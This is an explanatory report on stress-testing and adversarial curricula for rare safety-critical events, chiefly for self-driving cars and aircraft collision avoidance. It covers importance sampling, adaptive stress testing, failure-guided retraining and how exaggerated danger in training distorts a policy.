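# Training AI systems on progressively harder rare events: stress-testing and adversarial curricula

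## Why rare events go unlearned, and the training loop meant to fix it

In machine learning, stress-testing means deliberately searching for situations in which a trained system fails. An adversarial curriculum adds such situations to the system's training and makes them harder as the system improves. Engineers use both on self-driving cars, robots, game-playing programs and language models, because ordinary training data often contain very few of the situations that matter most for safety. It is harder to establish whether the practice also helps with dangers that nobody thought to create in training.

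One example of a rare event is a child stepping out from behind a parked van just as a car passes. A similar event happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says that a driverless Waymo car that had been travelling at 17 mph struck a nine-year-old near a school. She had got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the road between that car and a large SUV. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph and says that, in the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation, described in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether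 the car had shown appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. Braking hard and approaching slowly are different skills, and a simulator full of children behind vans might teach either, depending on its design.

### Policies, returns and levels

Most of the methods use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. The system learns a policy, a decision rule that maps its observations to actions. One run from start to finish, such as one drive down the street, is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes this expected return as an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

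That weighting can already make a careless policy score higher than a careful one. Suppose an uneventful drive earns 1 point, hitting a child loses 1,000, and a hidden child appears once in 100,000 drives. A policy that hits the child every time loses only 0.01 points per drive on average. If ignoring hidden pedestrians let the car go a little faster and earn 2% more on all the other drives, the careless policy would come out ahead. More data would not change this, because the problem is in the objective.

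The training distribution determines which kinds of episodes a system trains on and how often each appears. A tail event is unlikely in normal use, but how the system handles it matters a great deal. A level, or scenario, is one concrete setting of the environment, such as a van and a child in particular positions, with the child starting to run when the car is eight metres away. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes environments in which the designer leaves some "free parameters" open, and filling them in produces a level. Policies tend to overfit to the levels they train on, so Samvelyan tests them on unseen levels. These are often out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a source unlike the one that supplied the training levels. A cyclist coming out from behind a skip would be out-of-distribution for a car that had trained only on children and vans.

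In this report, a curriculum is a rule that changes the mix of training levels as the learner improves. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) uses the word more broadly, for any ordering of experience, including one that a person fixes before training starts. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) represents an adaptive curriculum as a probability distribution over levels at each training iteration, which shifts with the learner's history.

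### The arithmetic of rarity

If the child appears in one episode in 100,000 and the policy updates on batches of 10,000 episodes, the expected number of children per batch is 0.1. The chance that a batch has none is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. Nearly all the remaining batches contain exactly one child, which would give an estimated frequency of one in 10,000, ten times too high.

For an event of probability p and a batch of n episodes, the relative standard error of the estimated frequency is √((1 − p)/(np)). Here that comes to a little over 3, an error of roughly 300%. Getting it down to 10% would take about ten million episodes. A generator that makes the event common changes the picture completely:

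| How often the event occurs | Expected number in 10,000 episodes | Chance of a batch with none | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | about 300% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | about 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | effectively zero | 3% |

The last row describes events as the generator produces them, not as they occur on real streets. To recover real frequencies, we have to multiply each event by an importance weight, which is its real probability divided by its probability under the generator.

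In a preprint on self-driving cars, Liu and Feng (2022) put the crash rate of average US drivers at about 1.9 per million miles, and the fatality rate at roughly one per 100 million miles. Similarly, when language models act as agents over long stretches without supervision, observing even one rare failure can take an impractically large number of runs, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

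Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University named the problem the "curse of rarity". In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, published in 2024, they argue that the difficulty is that safety-critical events are rare and arise from combinations of an enormous number of variables (weather, road layout, the behaviour of everyone nearby), so most data carry almost no information about them. They reject the usual talk of a "long tail" because they think the shape of the distribution is irrelevant.

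Liu and Feng analyze the gradient, the list of small adjustments that training makes to a neural network's parameters. Training estimates it by averaging over a batch. They split the data into critical events and normal ones, and assume that the normal ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average. They then compare the ordinary estimate with one that sets every normal episode's contribution to zero. Both are correct on average, but the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 10^r times larger, where the "rarity" r is minus the base-10 logarithm of the event's probability. For the child behind the van, r is 5 and the factor is 100,000. Liu and Feng correctly describe this growth as exponential in rarity, but because r is a logarithm, the factor grows only as one over the probability.

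The result also assumes that the squared size of the gradient does not depend on whether the episode is critical. An empty street must produce a gradient about as large as a near-collision does, but in no consistent direction. Liu and Feng defend this assumption for the start of training, when the parameters are random, and say that it is not strictly necessary in practice. It seems less plausible later in training, once the policy has mastered empty streets and they produce only small corrections.

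Most of the case for manufacturing events comes from the simple batch arithmetic, and the theorem adds a reason to be selective about the rest of the data. Discarding the normal drives removes their noise but adds no drives with a child, so nine batches in ten would still give a gradient of exactly zero. Suppose every drive with a child pushes some parameter in the same direction by the same amount. Under the theorem's assumptions, the noise in the full batch is then about 1,000 times the signal. Filtering out the normal drives cuts that to about three times. If a generator raises the event to one drive in ten, the noise falls to a tenth of the signal even with the normal drives left in.

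Liu and Feng point out in the preprint that a car learning to avoid collisions needs near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient has to reflect both the penalty for hitting the child and the reward for stopping in time. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) also argues for near misses on statistical grounds, since they add informative samples and lower the variance of crash estimates without any extra crashes.

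The curse also worsens as a policy improves. A policy that fails a tenth as often needs ten times as many episodes to show the same number of failures. Liu and Feng describe a "dilemma zone" in which cars are not yet safe enough to deploy widely, but the data needed to make them safer can only come from wide deployment. When they wrote, no highly automated cars were commercially available. By January 2026, NHTSA estimated that 3,067 vehicles were running the Waymo system involved in the Santa Monica collision, so the dilemma has eased, though probably more for everyday hazards than for the rarest ones. Liu and Feng also suggest ways around the shortage, such as models that generalise better from little data, or roadside sensors that would spot the child before the car could. Stress-testing and curricula address the shortage directly by supplying more rare events.

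### The loop

The methods differ a great deal in their machinery, but nearly all of them run the same cycle.

1. Produce hard levels. The source may be a random draw from a fixed range (domain randomisation), a search through a simulator, a generative model, or an adversary that earns reward when the car fails.
2. Choose which levels to train on. Some rules favour high regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the learner's; others favour learnability, which peaks when the learner succeeds half the time.
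3. Update the policy on the chosen levels, usually mixed with ordinary ones.
4. Test the policy on levels kept apart from training, then go back to producing.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a "teacher" that produces and chooses levels for a "student", the policy. Domain randomisation is the special case in which the teacher scores every level the same and so picks at random.

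The choice of levels matters because many hard levels are useless for training. A car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) needs about 3.6 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, with no delay. If the level begins with the car at that speed and the child three metres ahead, braking cannot prevent contact, and the policy gets a penalty it cannot avoid. If the same level begins fifty metres further back, with the school in view, it becomes solvable because the policy can learn to arrive slowly. The regulator's question about Santa Monica concerns those fifty metres, and a generator that starts every level at the moment of danger would never train the policy to drive them.

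Updating the policy, in turn, changes which levels are hard. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* describes this coupling as particularly non-stationary, meaning that the training problem changes as the policy learns. A rising score on the current levels may therefore mean that the policy got better or that the levels got easier, and only a fixed test can separate the two.

The choice of test levels also matters. Fresh levels from the training generator show whether the policy has mastered that generator's range of vans and children, but they show little about dangers outside that range. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* uses both randomly generated levels and tasks that people designed by hand, and the hand-designed tasks come closer to testing what a safety engineer wants to know. The comparison should also include time spent on preparatory tasks. Narvekar and colleagues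 separate evaluations that ignore this time from those that count it, and a curriculum that looks good when the time is ignored can look poor once it is counted.

### Accidents, opponents and two uses of a stress-test

The child behind the van is an accident that happens with some frequency, however small, but a person who sticks tape on a road sign to fool the car's camera is an opponent, and the frequency of a weakness matters much less when there is an opponent. A flaw that random use would hit once in 100,000 attempts may turn up on every attempt after somebody finds it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats accidents and opponents as separate research problems, but suggests that systems hardened against worst-case adversaries "may" also cope better with accidents. Much of the work that uses adversaries to prepare systems for accidents relies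 on that hope. Real traffic to a deployed system can include both, and *SCARCE* (2026) shows how to ask how likely a chatbot is to break its safety policy on each turn if a given fraction of its users are hostile.

A stress-test can also be used to measure a car's safety or to train the car, and these purposes require different information. To measure safety, an engineer needs to know how likely each failure is on real streets. Training requires varied, solvable scenarios, and their exact probabilities matter less. According to Liu and Feng, the useful events for testing are the crashes most likely to happen in natural traffic, while training also needs near misses.

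*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) diagnoses failures in commercial driving software, which fails far less often than standard driver models. It searches for crashes and reduces them to a few underlying failure modes. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) instead turns adversarial tests into a training curriculum, with a penalty that keeps the generated traffic close to normal driving. Samvelyan's thesis covers both diagnosis and training. One method trains policies against adversarial levels and opponents, and another searches for weaknesses in a finished football-playing policy. That policy had serious tactical failings, although its creators had described it as having mastered the game.

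*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) lists training and validation as uses for simulated dangerous scenes. Training and validation must use different scenes, because when a system passes a scene it was trained on, the result reveals very little about its undiscovered failures.

### Where the methods came from

Self-play is the oldest part of this training loop. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces machine learning in games from Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which tuned the weights of hand-made features, through the backgammon program TD-Gammon to AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. A program that plays a copy of itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so the games get harder as it improves. Plaat calls this a natural curriculum, and Narvekar and colleagues count TD-Gammon and AlphaGo among the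 systems that used curricula without calling them that.

Deliberate curricula began with Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on grammar learning and became more widely known through the work of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2009. These curricula went from easy to hard to speed up learning of a given task, and were not aimed at rare events. According to *SPADE* (2026), later work generated training environments automatically instead of picking them from a fixed pool, an approach Michael Dennis and colleagues formalised in 2020 as unsupervised environment design.

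Roboticists approached the problem differently. Their simulators never quite matched reality, so in 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues varied the simulated images at random, hoping the real world would look like one more variation. This method, called domain randomisation, did not adapt to the learner. Around the same time, image-recognition researchers were training classifiers on pictures that an attacker's algorithm had altered slightly to cause mistakes. This adversarial training is the loop's nearest ancestor, since the attack changes whenever the classifier does. Its record was mixed, and in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues judged that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks. They also complained that research focused too much on tiny alterations to a picture, when real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those.

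In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues argued for work on accidents. They noted that stop signs can be tilted, covered, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer, and that huge collections of driving data had not made cars reliable in such cases. They called for simulated stress-tests to find systems' breaking points, and for "highly unusual but helpful data sources" to train on afterwards. They expected more experience of unusual situations to make a system more robust, and offered this as a direction for research.

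## Searching a simulator for the likeliest failures

A simulator can replay the street with the parked van millions of times without hurting anybody. But if scenes appear as often as they do in real life, nearly all of those runs show empty streets, so engineers change how often each kind of scene appears. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* separates three goals: finding any failure at all, finding the likeliest failure, and estimating the probability that some failure will occur. Even a freak accident meets the first goal. The other two also require a model of how probable each disturbance is, such as a pedestrian's sudden step or an error in a sensor reading, and their results can only be as good as that model.

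### Importance sampling

Suppose a car fails in one run in 100,000, so that plain sampling needs about 10 million runs for a relative error of 10%. Importance sampling draws the runs from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the exaggeration. The estimate of the failure probability, P̂, is

P̂ = (1/n) × Σ wᵢCᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th scene, Cᵢ is 1 if the car fails in it and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the scene's real probability and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the proposal. The ratio wᵢ is the importance weight. The estimate is right on average for any proposal that gives a nonzero probability to every failure scene that could occur in reality.

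An ideal proposal for this car might make half the runs fail without changing the failing scenes' relative odds. Every failing scene is then 50,000 times as common as in reality, so its weight is 1/50,000, or 0.00002. If 53 of 100 runs fail, the estimate is 53 × 0.00002/100, or 1.06 in 100,000. This method needs 100 runs instead of 10 million to reach a relative error of 10%. If the proposal made every run fail, with the same relative odds, a single run would give the exact answer. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody can build that proposal, because its formula contains the probability the engineer wants to find.

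A poor proposal can be worse than none. Suppose six runs in a million fail because of hidden children and another four because of cyclists, but the engineer thought only of children, and the proposal produces a cyclist failure once in ten million runs. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no such failure. It will give a failure rate of about six in a million, which is 40% too low, and nothing in the data will look wrong. About once in 10,000 such tests, a cyclist failure will appear with a weight of 40 and raise the estimate to 4%, or 4,000 times the truth. The average over all tests is still correct, but that doesn't help somebody who runs only one. Reijsbergen, in a thesis on rare-event simulation, warns that the damage from an unsuitable proposal can match the gains from a good one, and that the variance can even be infinite.

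One safeguard is to draw some runs from the real distribution. If a tenth of the runs come from it, no weight can exceed 10. This limit prevents the leap, but the cyclist is still about as hard to find.

Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, applied a step-by-step version of this mixture at NASA. They tested it on a toy model of an aircraft landing in gusts, which was simple enough that they could calculate the true failure probability, about 4.0 in ten trillion. Random sampling would need over a trillion landings to see one failure. They trained an adversary on 25,000 landings, ran 10 million weighted ones, and estimated the probability at 3.3 in ten trillion, with a standard error of 1.4. That is close for so rare an event. But they also found that a partly trained adversary consistently gives underestimates,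 which make a system look safer than it is.

### Moving towards failure in stages

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal gradually. O'Kelly and colleagues used it to test a deep-learning driver on a simulated stretch of the I-80 highway, with other traffic that imitated recorded human driving. Their safety score was the smallest time to collision during a run, meaning the time left before impact if the vehicles kept their current speeds. The method goes round the following cycle:

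1. Draw a batch of scenes from the current proposal, which at first is ordinary traffic, and score each one.
2. Set a provisional danger threshold that only the worst runs cross. O'Kelly and colleagues usually let through between 1% and 20% of the batch.
3. Give each of those runs its importance weight, so that plausible scenes count for more than freakish ones.
4. Shift the proposal towards the weighted runs and draw again, until the threshold reaches the level of danger that the engineer cares about.

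In the first batch, the worst tenth of runs might come within four seconds of a collision. After the shift, four seconds is an ordinary result, and the worst tenth of the next batch might come within two and a half. The method gets its name from the last step, which fits a distribution to the weighted runs by choosing the closest member of a fixed family, as judged by a standard measure from information theory.

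O'Kelly and colleagues found 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling did, with larger gains for rarer events. This is far less than the 100,000-fold improvement in the ideal example. Their search covered the other vehicles' starting positions and speeds, as well as the parameters of the neural networks that drove them, and importance weights become unstable with so many variables.

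Multilevel splitting needs no fitted distribution. It writes the probability of failure as a product of much larger probabilities:

P(F < τ) = P(F < τ₁) × P(F < τ₂ | F < τ₁) × … × P(F < τ | F < τ_last)

F is the safety score, and the thresholds tighten from left to right. To estimate the factors, the engineer runs a batch of ordinary scenes and keeps, for example, the 10% that came closest to a collision. The highest safety score among the kept scenes becomes the first threshold. The engineer then refills the batch with copies of those scenes, alters each copy slightly at random, and rejects any alteration that raises its score above the threshold. The closest 10% of the new batch determine the next threshold, and so on.

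A failure probability of one in 100,000 can be split into five stages, each with a probability of one in ten. If the runs at each stage were independent, 4,500 per stage, or 22,500 in total, would reduce the relative error to 10%. Copied runs resemble one another, so more are needed, but still far fewer than the 10 million that direct random sampling would take.

The two methods can find different failures. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022), in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, tried both on a simulated car that had to follow another. The cross-entropy search converged on a single cluster of dangerous scenes, while splitting found several. Both methods need a graded score. If the simulator reports only "crash" or "no crash", a first batch of 10,000 runs will usually contain no crash, and the search cannot rank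 one run above another.

### Adaptive stress testing

O'Kelly and colleagues fixed each scene at the start and then let it play out. Many accidents build up over a series of small events, and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends the cross-entropy method to such sequences. Adaptive stress testing was already doing something similar for a different goal, the single likeliest path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set it up as a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner is an adversary. At each time step the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's acceleration, and the system under test responds. The adversary's reward has three parts:

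- at every step before the end, the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability;
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the system has failed;
- at the end, if it has not failed, a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed failure.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in failure, the adversary gets the highest reward for the likeliest one. A crash that needs ten disturbances, each with a probability of one half (about 1 in 1,000 together), gets a higher reward than a crash that needs one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The distance penalty guides the search before it has found any failure. The gap between bonus and penalty has to be large enough to keep the adversary from choosing a very probable path on which nothing goes wrong.

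Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled software whose internal state the researchers could not see, so their adversary chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds reproduces the same flight, so a tree search could return to a promising moment and try different seeds from there.

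The search found a near-collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. Lee and colleagues started the aircraft in positions likely to lead to trouble and an adversary then flew them, so the 18% is not a failure rate. When a search found no near-collision, they could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed one.

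Some of the failures were useful to the designers. In several two-aircraft cases, the planes crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to react, so the plane told to climb was now the lower one and rose towards the other. In some three-aircraft cases, the system's pairwise messages contradicted each other, and all three planes received the same instruction. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem and was working on it. Other failures required a pilot to swerve violently at the last moment. The designers could have made the system intervene earlier in those cases, but it would then also have issued alerts on a great many harmless flights.

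Lee and colleagues also ran the new system and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the adversary when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting encounters, they found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. Large random simulations had already shown ACAS X to be safer overall, by 17% to 54% depending on the set of encounters, but the paired search added specific cases in which it did worse than TCAS.

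*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren and Corso, 2020) argues that the likeliest failure is worth knowing because it reveals a weakness and because no other failure can be more likely. The second benefit is smaller than it sounds because the bound applies to each path separately, and a million slightly different paths, each less likely than the likeliest one, can add up to a much larger risk. The search may also miss the likeliest failure. One of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and Lipkis and Agogino caution that people easily misread such figures as proof of exceptionally low risk.

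The method has two well-known faults. It can return crashes that the car could not avoid, and it can return the same kind of crash repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated both with two simulated cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. The researchers asked for 25 failures, and in all 25 the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it.

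They tried a separate remedy for each fault. With a bonus for paths unlike those already found, the 25 failures included 15 of the old kind, four in which the car braked too little, and six in which the second car came too close to the first. In another experiment, they counted a crash only if the car had broken formal rules about safe distances and braking. Most of the crashes then involved improper driving for more than a quarter of the run. However, the rules apply only to the car's response once a collision is imminent. A car that approaches a school too fast and then brakes perfectly would pass, so this filter would discard crashes that could teach a system to slow down early.

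Adaptive stress testing was still finding repetitive failures in 2026, when *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* applied it to a commercial self-driving truck. As a neighbouring vehicle cut in, the adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. None of 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, which shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but nearly all were variations on one pattern. A rival method repeatedly keeps the most dangerous 30% of its samples and retrains a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to produce more like them. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and required errors that were much more likely to occur. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of them.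 The other five were avoidable, and are probably more useful for training than the roughly 280 similar collisions that adaptive stress testing found.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same system

All of these searches become harder as the system improves, and a graded score is not always available. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, DeepMind, 2018) gets around both problems by using a half-trained agent's failures to guide the search. A half-trained agent fails often, and its failures are a useful guide if the finished agent fails in roughly the same situations.

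For each training episode, they recorded the starting conditions, the outcome, and how far the agent's training had progressed. They trained a neural network on these records to predict failure. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions from the usual distribution, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used the predictions to build an importance-sampling proposal. Because the outcome also depends on chance events after the start, the best proposal weights each starting condition by the square root of its failure probability.

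One test was a simulated car that had to stay off the walls of a track, and the other was a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing:

| Episodes needed | Car, random testing | Car, with predictor | Humanoid, random testing | Humanoid, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, 95% of the time | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

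Random testing needed more episodes to measure the humanoid agent's reliability than the roughly 300,000 it had trained for. The predictor cut the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but the number needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The
 second gain was smaller because a good estimate requires the predictor to cover every dangerous region, while finding one failure requires it to be right about only one.

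Uesato and colleagues also tried simply rerunning the finished agent on situations where it had failed during training. This often worked well, but it found no failures for one humanoid, because the agent had learned to handle those situations and still failed in others. Testing on a list of known failures after fixing them has the same problem.

Their method relies on weak and strong agents failing in related ways, and they acknowledge that it does not work if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They suggest running random testing alongside it, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects the predictor as test results come in, retraining it where data are plentiful and reweighting it where they are scarce, though a poor initial predictor still slows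 the correction.

### Removing the uneventful driving

Liu and Feng's argument about the curse of rarity, that normal driving adds noise and almost no information, also applies to an adversary that is learning to cause crashes. In 2023, Feng, Sun, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan turned it into a testing method in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which trained the surrounding traffic to challenge a self-driving car. They kept only the moments when a crash was a realistic possibility within about the next second, and joined them as if they followed directly on each other. In one task, where a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned a reward for each crash, this removed 99.3% of the time steps and 80.5% of the episodes completely. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an identical network trained on all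 the data learned nothing.

Feng and colleagues measured a crash rate by letting nearly all the traffic drive naturally. At selected moments, one vehicle made a hostile manoeuvre with a learned probability, and the researchers later corrected the crash count using importance weights. In a two-lane highway simulation, the car being tested crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests, compared with 1.6 of every ten million under natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, a speed-up of roughly 2,100 times. On 25-kilometre drives, the speed-up was about 940 times, because nearly every episode contained a critical moment and few whole episodes could be excluded.

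They also drove a real car around two test tracks while a computer fed simulated traffic into its driving software. The crash estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With natural traffic, this would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track, so the method was around 100,000 times faster.

In one version of the method, the adversary gathered its training data with the same policy that it was improving. It produced more and more crashes, but the weighted crash rate came out too low, which made the vehicle being tested look safer than it was. The adversary had presumably concentrated on some kinds of crash and neglected others, as in the earlier example of the proposal that left out cyclists. Feng and colleagues avoided this by gathering the data with a fixed policy. Their simulator also varied only the road layout and the movements of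 other vehicles, so it could not have found a failure caused by fog, however fast it ran.

In these experiments, Feng and colleagues trained the network that controlled the traffic. They did not change the car under test, and left training it on the near misses to future work.

### From finding failures to fixing them

Dagdanov and colleagues put the failures back into training. Their agent controlled only the accelerator and brake of a car following another on a straight road. Each scene was defined by the starting speeds of both cars, the gap between them, and the leading car's target speed. The agent first trained for 300,000 steps on evenly distributed scenes. A search then ran 8,192 simulations against it and stored them in a library. For the next 300,000 steps, half the scenes came from the library, with a preference for recent additions, and half were ordinary, which limits the distortion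 that oversampling dangerous scenes can cause. They ran this cycle three times, with a separate agent for each of five search methods. Collisions in ordinary scenes became less frequent with each round.

To find new failures, they then ran three of the search methods against all the finished agents and randomly picked 1,000 risky scenes from the results, each with a time to collision below five seconds.

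| Search method used in training | Collisions in the 1,000 new scenes |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced grid | 328 |
| Random sampling | 182 |
| Bayesian optimisation (a statistical model of the score picks the next scene) | 137 |
| Cross-entropy | 105 |
| Multilevel splitting | 27 |

All five agents had the same amount of training, so the difference between 182 and 27 comes from the scenes they practised on. This is good evidence that the choice of search matters, and that practice on found failures carries over to different failures of the same type. But the comparison favours the last three agents, because the new scenes came from the same three searches that supplied their libraries. Old and new scenes also varied in the same four numbers, and none contained a pedestrian, a bend or a third car. The comparison includes no agent that stopped after the first 300,000 steps, so it can't show how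 much even the best agent improved after that.

A simple rule-based driver, which uses a formula from 2000 to keep a safe gap, had no collisions in the 1,000 scenes. This proves that every scene was solvable, which searches of this kind don't guarantee. After three rounds of searching and retraining, the best learned driver was still less safe in these scenes than the rule-based one.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) has a cleaner comparison, although its failures came from records of past runs and not from a search. An indoor robot had trouble with blank walls and thin objects. Further training on 40,000 extra samples from such places lowered its failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same number of samples from everywhere lowered it only to 34%. Choosing the data therefore accounted for 16 of the 28 percentage points of improvement. These failure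 rates come from sampled runs, which are a gentler test than a fresh search for weaknesses.

Retraining makes old failure records out of date, so a new search needs some care. *DreamTest* (2026) predicts an agent's failures by simulating its future inside a learned model of the environment. It identifies two flaws in earlier evaluations. Some relied on failures recorded during training that the finished agent might no longer commit. Others started the search from known failures and counted finding them again as a success. *DreamTest* reruns every case with the final agent and counts only new failures. Under those rules, its best versions still found more failures on average than earlier methods in all three of its test environments.

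*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that the most difficult tasks may not expose an agent's failures, and recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where the agent is weak. Failures found on a stand-in, such as a simulator, often do not transfer to the system it represents. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) addresses this by using a small number of tests on the target system to correct the stand-in's predictions. Its method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling or standard adaptive testing in driving, robot-arm and four-legged walking tasks.

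## Training on exaggerated danger without distorting behaviour

Dagdanov and colleagues retrained their self-driving car on the failures they had found, but used ordinary scenes for half of the retraining. A system trained mostly on disasters can learn to drive as if one were always likely. This risk depends largely on whether the system can detect the danger in advance.

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van, and an empty shopping trolley may be about to roll out from behind it. The car cannot see the trolley and must either stop or drive on. The penalty is 1 for a needless stop, 50 for a collision, and 0 for a stop that avoids a collision. On real streets the trolley is there 1% of the time. The average penalty is therefore 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 for driving on and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for stopping, so the best policy is to drive on.

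Now suppose a generator puts a trolley behind half the vans in training, fifty times the real rate. The average penalty is 25 for driving on and 0.5 for stopping, so the policy learns to stop at every van. That is correct on the training streets, but on real ones stopping has almost twice the average penalty of driving on. Even doubling the real rate would cause this, because the two choices have equal average penalties when a trolley is there once in 51 times. Putting a trolley behind half the vans affects the decision in the same way as keeping the real rate and setting the collision penalty to 4,950.

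If the car can detect the trolley in time, the distortion disappears, because the policy can learn to stop for a trolley and to drive on when the road is clear. Each rule is best in its own situation however often that situation comes up, so the extra trolleys only give the policy more practice at stopping.

Many hazards fall in between. Suppose the car detects wheels under the van in 90% of cases with a trolley, and wrongly detects them in 9% of cases without one. On real streets, a trolley is present at about 9% of the vans with apparent wheels and 0.1% of the rest. The best policy stops only when it detects wheels, with an average penalty of about 0.14. In the exaggerated training set, a trolley is present at 10% of the vans without visible wheels, so a policy trained on it stops at those vans too and learns to ignore a very useful clue.

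Importance weights can undo this. If each training drive with a trolley counts 0.02 times and each drive without one counts 1.98 times, the average costs go back to 0.5 and 0.99.

### Curriculum-induced covariate shift

Statisticians call a mismatch between the inputs a system trains on and those it meets in use a covariate shift. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, analysed the version that a curriculum causes, which they named curriculum-induced covariate shift. It does harm when it involves "aleatoric" parameters, meaning features of the level that the policy cannot determine from what it has experienced so far. They write the value of a policy π after a history τ of observations and actions as

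V(π | τ) ∝ Σ P(θ) × P(τ | θ) × V(π | τ, θ)

The sum runs over every possible setting θ of the level's features. A curriculum changes only P(θ), how often each setting occurs. If the history rules out all settings but one, as with the visible trolley, the sum has a single term, and changing P(θ) cannot change which policy comes out best. If several settings remain possible, P(θ) determines how much each one counts, and the best policy under the curriculum may differ from the best one in reality. The analysis assumes that the curriculum never drops a real setting completely, since a policy may do badly on settings absent from its training.

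The simplest correction, "naive grounding", draws the hidden features at their real frequencies and lets the curriculum control everything else. Jiang and colleagues tried it on a game in which an agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the agent cannot tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time, for a reward of 3, and the banana is correct the other 30%, for a reward of 10. Always eating the banana therefore gives an average reward of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for always eating the apple.

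Agents trained on random levels levelled off at a return of about 1.0, because crossing the rooms is hard to learn without a curriculum. A curriculum that favoured high-regret levels and controlled both rooms and fruit did even worse. It kept changing which fruit was usually correct, so the agent never settled on one. When the curriculum controlled only the rooms, the agent learned to eat the banana and to cross more rooms.

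Naive grounding works there because the fruit affects only the final reward. It is less suited to a hazard that affects the whole episode, because it makes the hazard as rare in training as in reality. For these cases Jiang and colleagues built a method called SAMPLR, which works as follows:

1. The curriculum picks a level, such as a very icy road, and the car starts driving.
2. At each moment, the program works out how likely each hidden condition is, given the real frequency of ice and everything the car has experienced on this drive.
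3. It draws hidden conditions from those odds and simulates the car's chosen action under them.
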